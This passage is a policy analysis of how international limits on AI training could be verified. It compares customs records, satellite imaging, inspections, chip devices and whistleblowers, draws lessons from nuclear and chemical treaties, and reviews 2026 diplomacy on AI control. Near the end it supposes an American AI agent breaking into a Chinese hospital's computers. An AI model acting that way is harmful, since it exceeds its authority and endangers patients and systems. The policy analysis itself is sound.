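Enforcing a limit on training requires evidence about what is happening inside another country. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible source, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, then devices built into chips. The table follows that order and adds whistleblowers.

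| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, customs and bank records | Large purchases of chips, and who first received them | Smuggled chips, and chips that a country makes for itself |
| Satellite and infrared images, and data on power use | A large data centre, its heat and its growth | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are doing |
| Inspection of data centres | The number and type of chips, and records of their use | Sites that nobody has declared, and records that staff have falsified |
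| Devices or software built into chips | A chip's location, and whether someone has connected it to many others without permission | Older chips without the device, and chips whose owners have tampered with it |
| Whistleblowers | A secret project and its purpose | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened |

Outsiders can already learn a lot about large sites without any right to send inspectors. In November 2026 the private research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. It estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if the true capacity were three times as high, Horinger would still be far behind Colossus 2.

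Checking compliance with a treaty would take more precision. Suppose an estimate for a site with 100,000 chips could be wrong by 20%. The 20,000 chips in doubt could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about six days. An estimate of capacity also doesn't show what the chips are doing, so an inspector would eventually have to go inside.

Records miss smuggling, for example. American export controls restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Both statements can be true, because a seller knows its first buyer but may not know where the buyer sends the chips. Nvidia's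 records also don't cover Huawei's chips, which only Huawei or the Chinese government could account for.

A whistleblower can explain what a building is used for, which satellite images can't show. Countries would have to give staff a safe way to report to an international body. An engineer who reports a secret government project to the same government will probably achieve nothing, and one who reveals it to foreigners may be charged with espionage.

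Several weak methods can work fairly well together. If three methods each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. That would be enough in the two-country example when the lead was worth $100 billion, but not when it was worth $400 billion. The methods are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a government that buys smuggled chips will probably also hide the building and choose its staff carefully.

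### Nuclear and chemical inspections

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in September that Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared existential risk and that AI deserved a similar response, as 정 (2026) reported in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries approved its statute in 1956 and expanded its role under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

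Nuclear inspection relies on measuring a scarce material that a bomb needs. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors compare how much material enters a plant with how much leaves it to check whether any is missing. Computer chips are also physical and countable, and a few companies make the best ones. But chips have far more ordinary uses than plutonium, and a trained model is much easier to move than a bomb. Once a country has trained a model, it can copy it onto a few disks and return the chips to ordinary use.

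The treaty also gave countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power in return for accepting inspections. An AI treaty could similarly offer access to models or computing power. Scholefield and colleagues consider this and trade the two most promising incentives. Such access might appeal to Kenya or Kazakhstan, but it would offer little to the United States or China.

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI treaties is that an AI treaty would have to require the United States and China to accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them, or the other three countries it recognises as nuclear powers, to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The IAEA also refers serious breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

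Nuclear inspectors have also had important failures. They missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Still, the great majority of countries have never built nuclear weapons, so the system has probably been useful.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match in some ways. Many of the chemicals it covers have peaceful uses, as AI chips do. The treaty applies the same rules to every member, including the United States and China. Inspectors visit ordinary factories under procedures that protect trade secrets, and members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site where it suspects a violation, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25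 years. International investigators also found that Syria's government had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection methods could work in a data centre, where inspectors could count chips without reading a company's code. But the political conditions are much less favourable for AI. Great powers accepted chemical weapons inspections partly because they no longer thought they needed those weapons, and they do think they need AI.

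AI companies could adopt the nuclear system's safety visits without a treaty. The IAEA sends teams to nuclear plants to read safety procedures and interview staff about how seriously they take safety. Similar teams visiting AI companies would not discover a secret training run, but they might have found that OpenAI's staff were letting tests continue after an alert.

### The American position

At the UN on 22 September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), and said the Justice Department would keep watch on AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that he had earlier called the existential threat from AI a "hoax".

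The heads of the two leading American AI companies disagreed in public. The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). These requests fall short of enforcement, but they are far from treating international oversight as a plot.

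The administration also interrupted existing cooperation with Britain. In late September it asked American developers to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It reasoned that the United States should test the models first because the companies were American, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies reportedly did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

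The administration reversed its decision about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work, and adds that Trump's AI task force had just said developers must report security incidents. By December the British institute was publishing results for OpenAI's newest models. The episode still matters for the treaty design above, which relies on national institutes to test models and share results. Britain has one of the best such institutes and is a close American ally, yet it lost access to American models because of a White House request. An institute would need a legal right of access before other countries could depend on it.

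### What governments have signed

Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. They want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when models cross capability thresholds.

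Even if UN members created the institution exactly as the call proposes, it could only convene a meeting about a dangerous model and could not stop the model or penalise anyone. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories.

Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron organised in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies promise to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. These could help in incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but each company would decide when to use its own mechanism.

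The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but each country's own authorities set or recognise those standards, so a country with weak ones could comply easily. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories promise to share information about serious incidents. They agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" at the international level.

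An early copy of the declaration, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The wording changed slightly after the meeting, and the later Dutch copy adds verification to that list but doesn't describe a method. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

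Britain wants to go further when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

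The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than Paris. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text, and it has no inspectors, so nobody could enforce the result. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both countries. Burnham's government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order has a drawback, because a country that promises independent checks needs a law that makes companies submit to them.

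| Text | Who has agreed | Strongest commitment | What enforcement would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | To explore creating an international institution | The institution itself, thresholds and penalties |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | To comply with national safety standards and build shutdown mechanisms | Common limits, inspectors and penalties |
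| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Nobody yet | Human control, incident reports and independent checks | An agreed text, and everything above |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The United States and China | To talk, and to use a channel for AI incidents | Any limit on either country's AI |
| US–China summit, November 2026 | Both leaders, by the American account | To involve humans in military decisions made with AI | A written text and a way to check it |

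### Washington and Beijing

Trump has dealt with China directly despite his objection to a "globalist scheme". After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

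Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

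A promise to keep humans involved in approving targets is among the hardest AI commitments for two rivals to check. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre, but not whether an officer read a list of targets before approving it. Even an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute counts as "involved". A limit on training runs would be much easier to verify, but neither government has said they discussed one.

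The incident channel may be useful even though it sets no limits. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese investigators might trace the attack before Washington reported it, and could then compare the report with what they already knew. After several incidents, each government would have some evidence of whether the other reports honestly, which it would want before trusting the other's safety institute.
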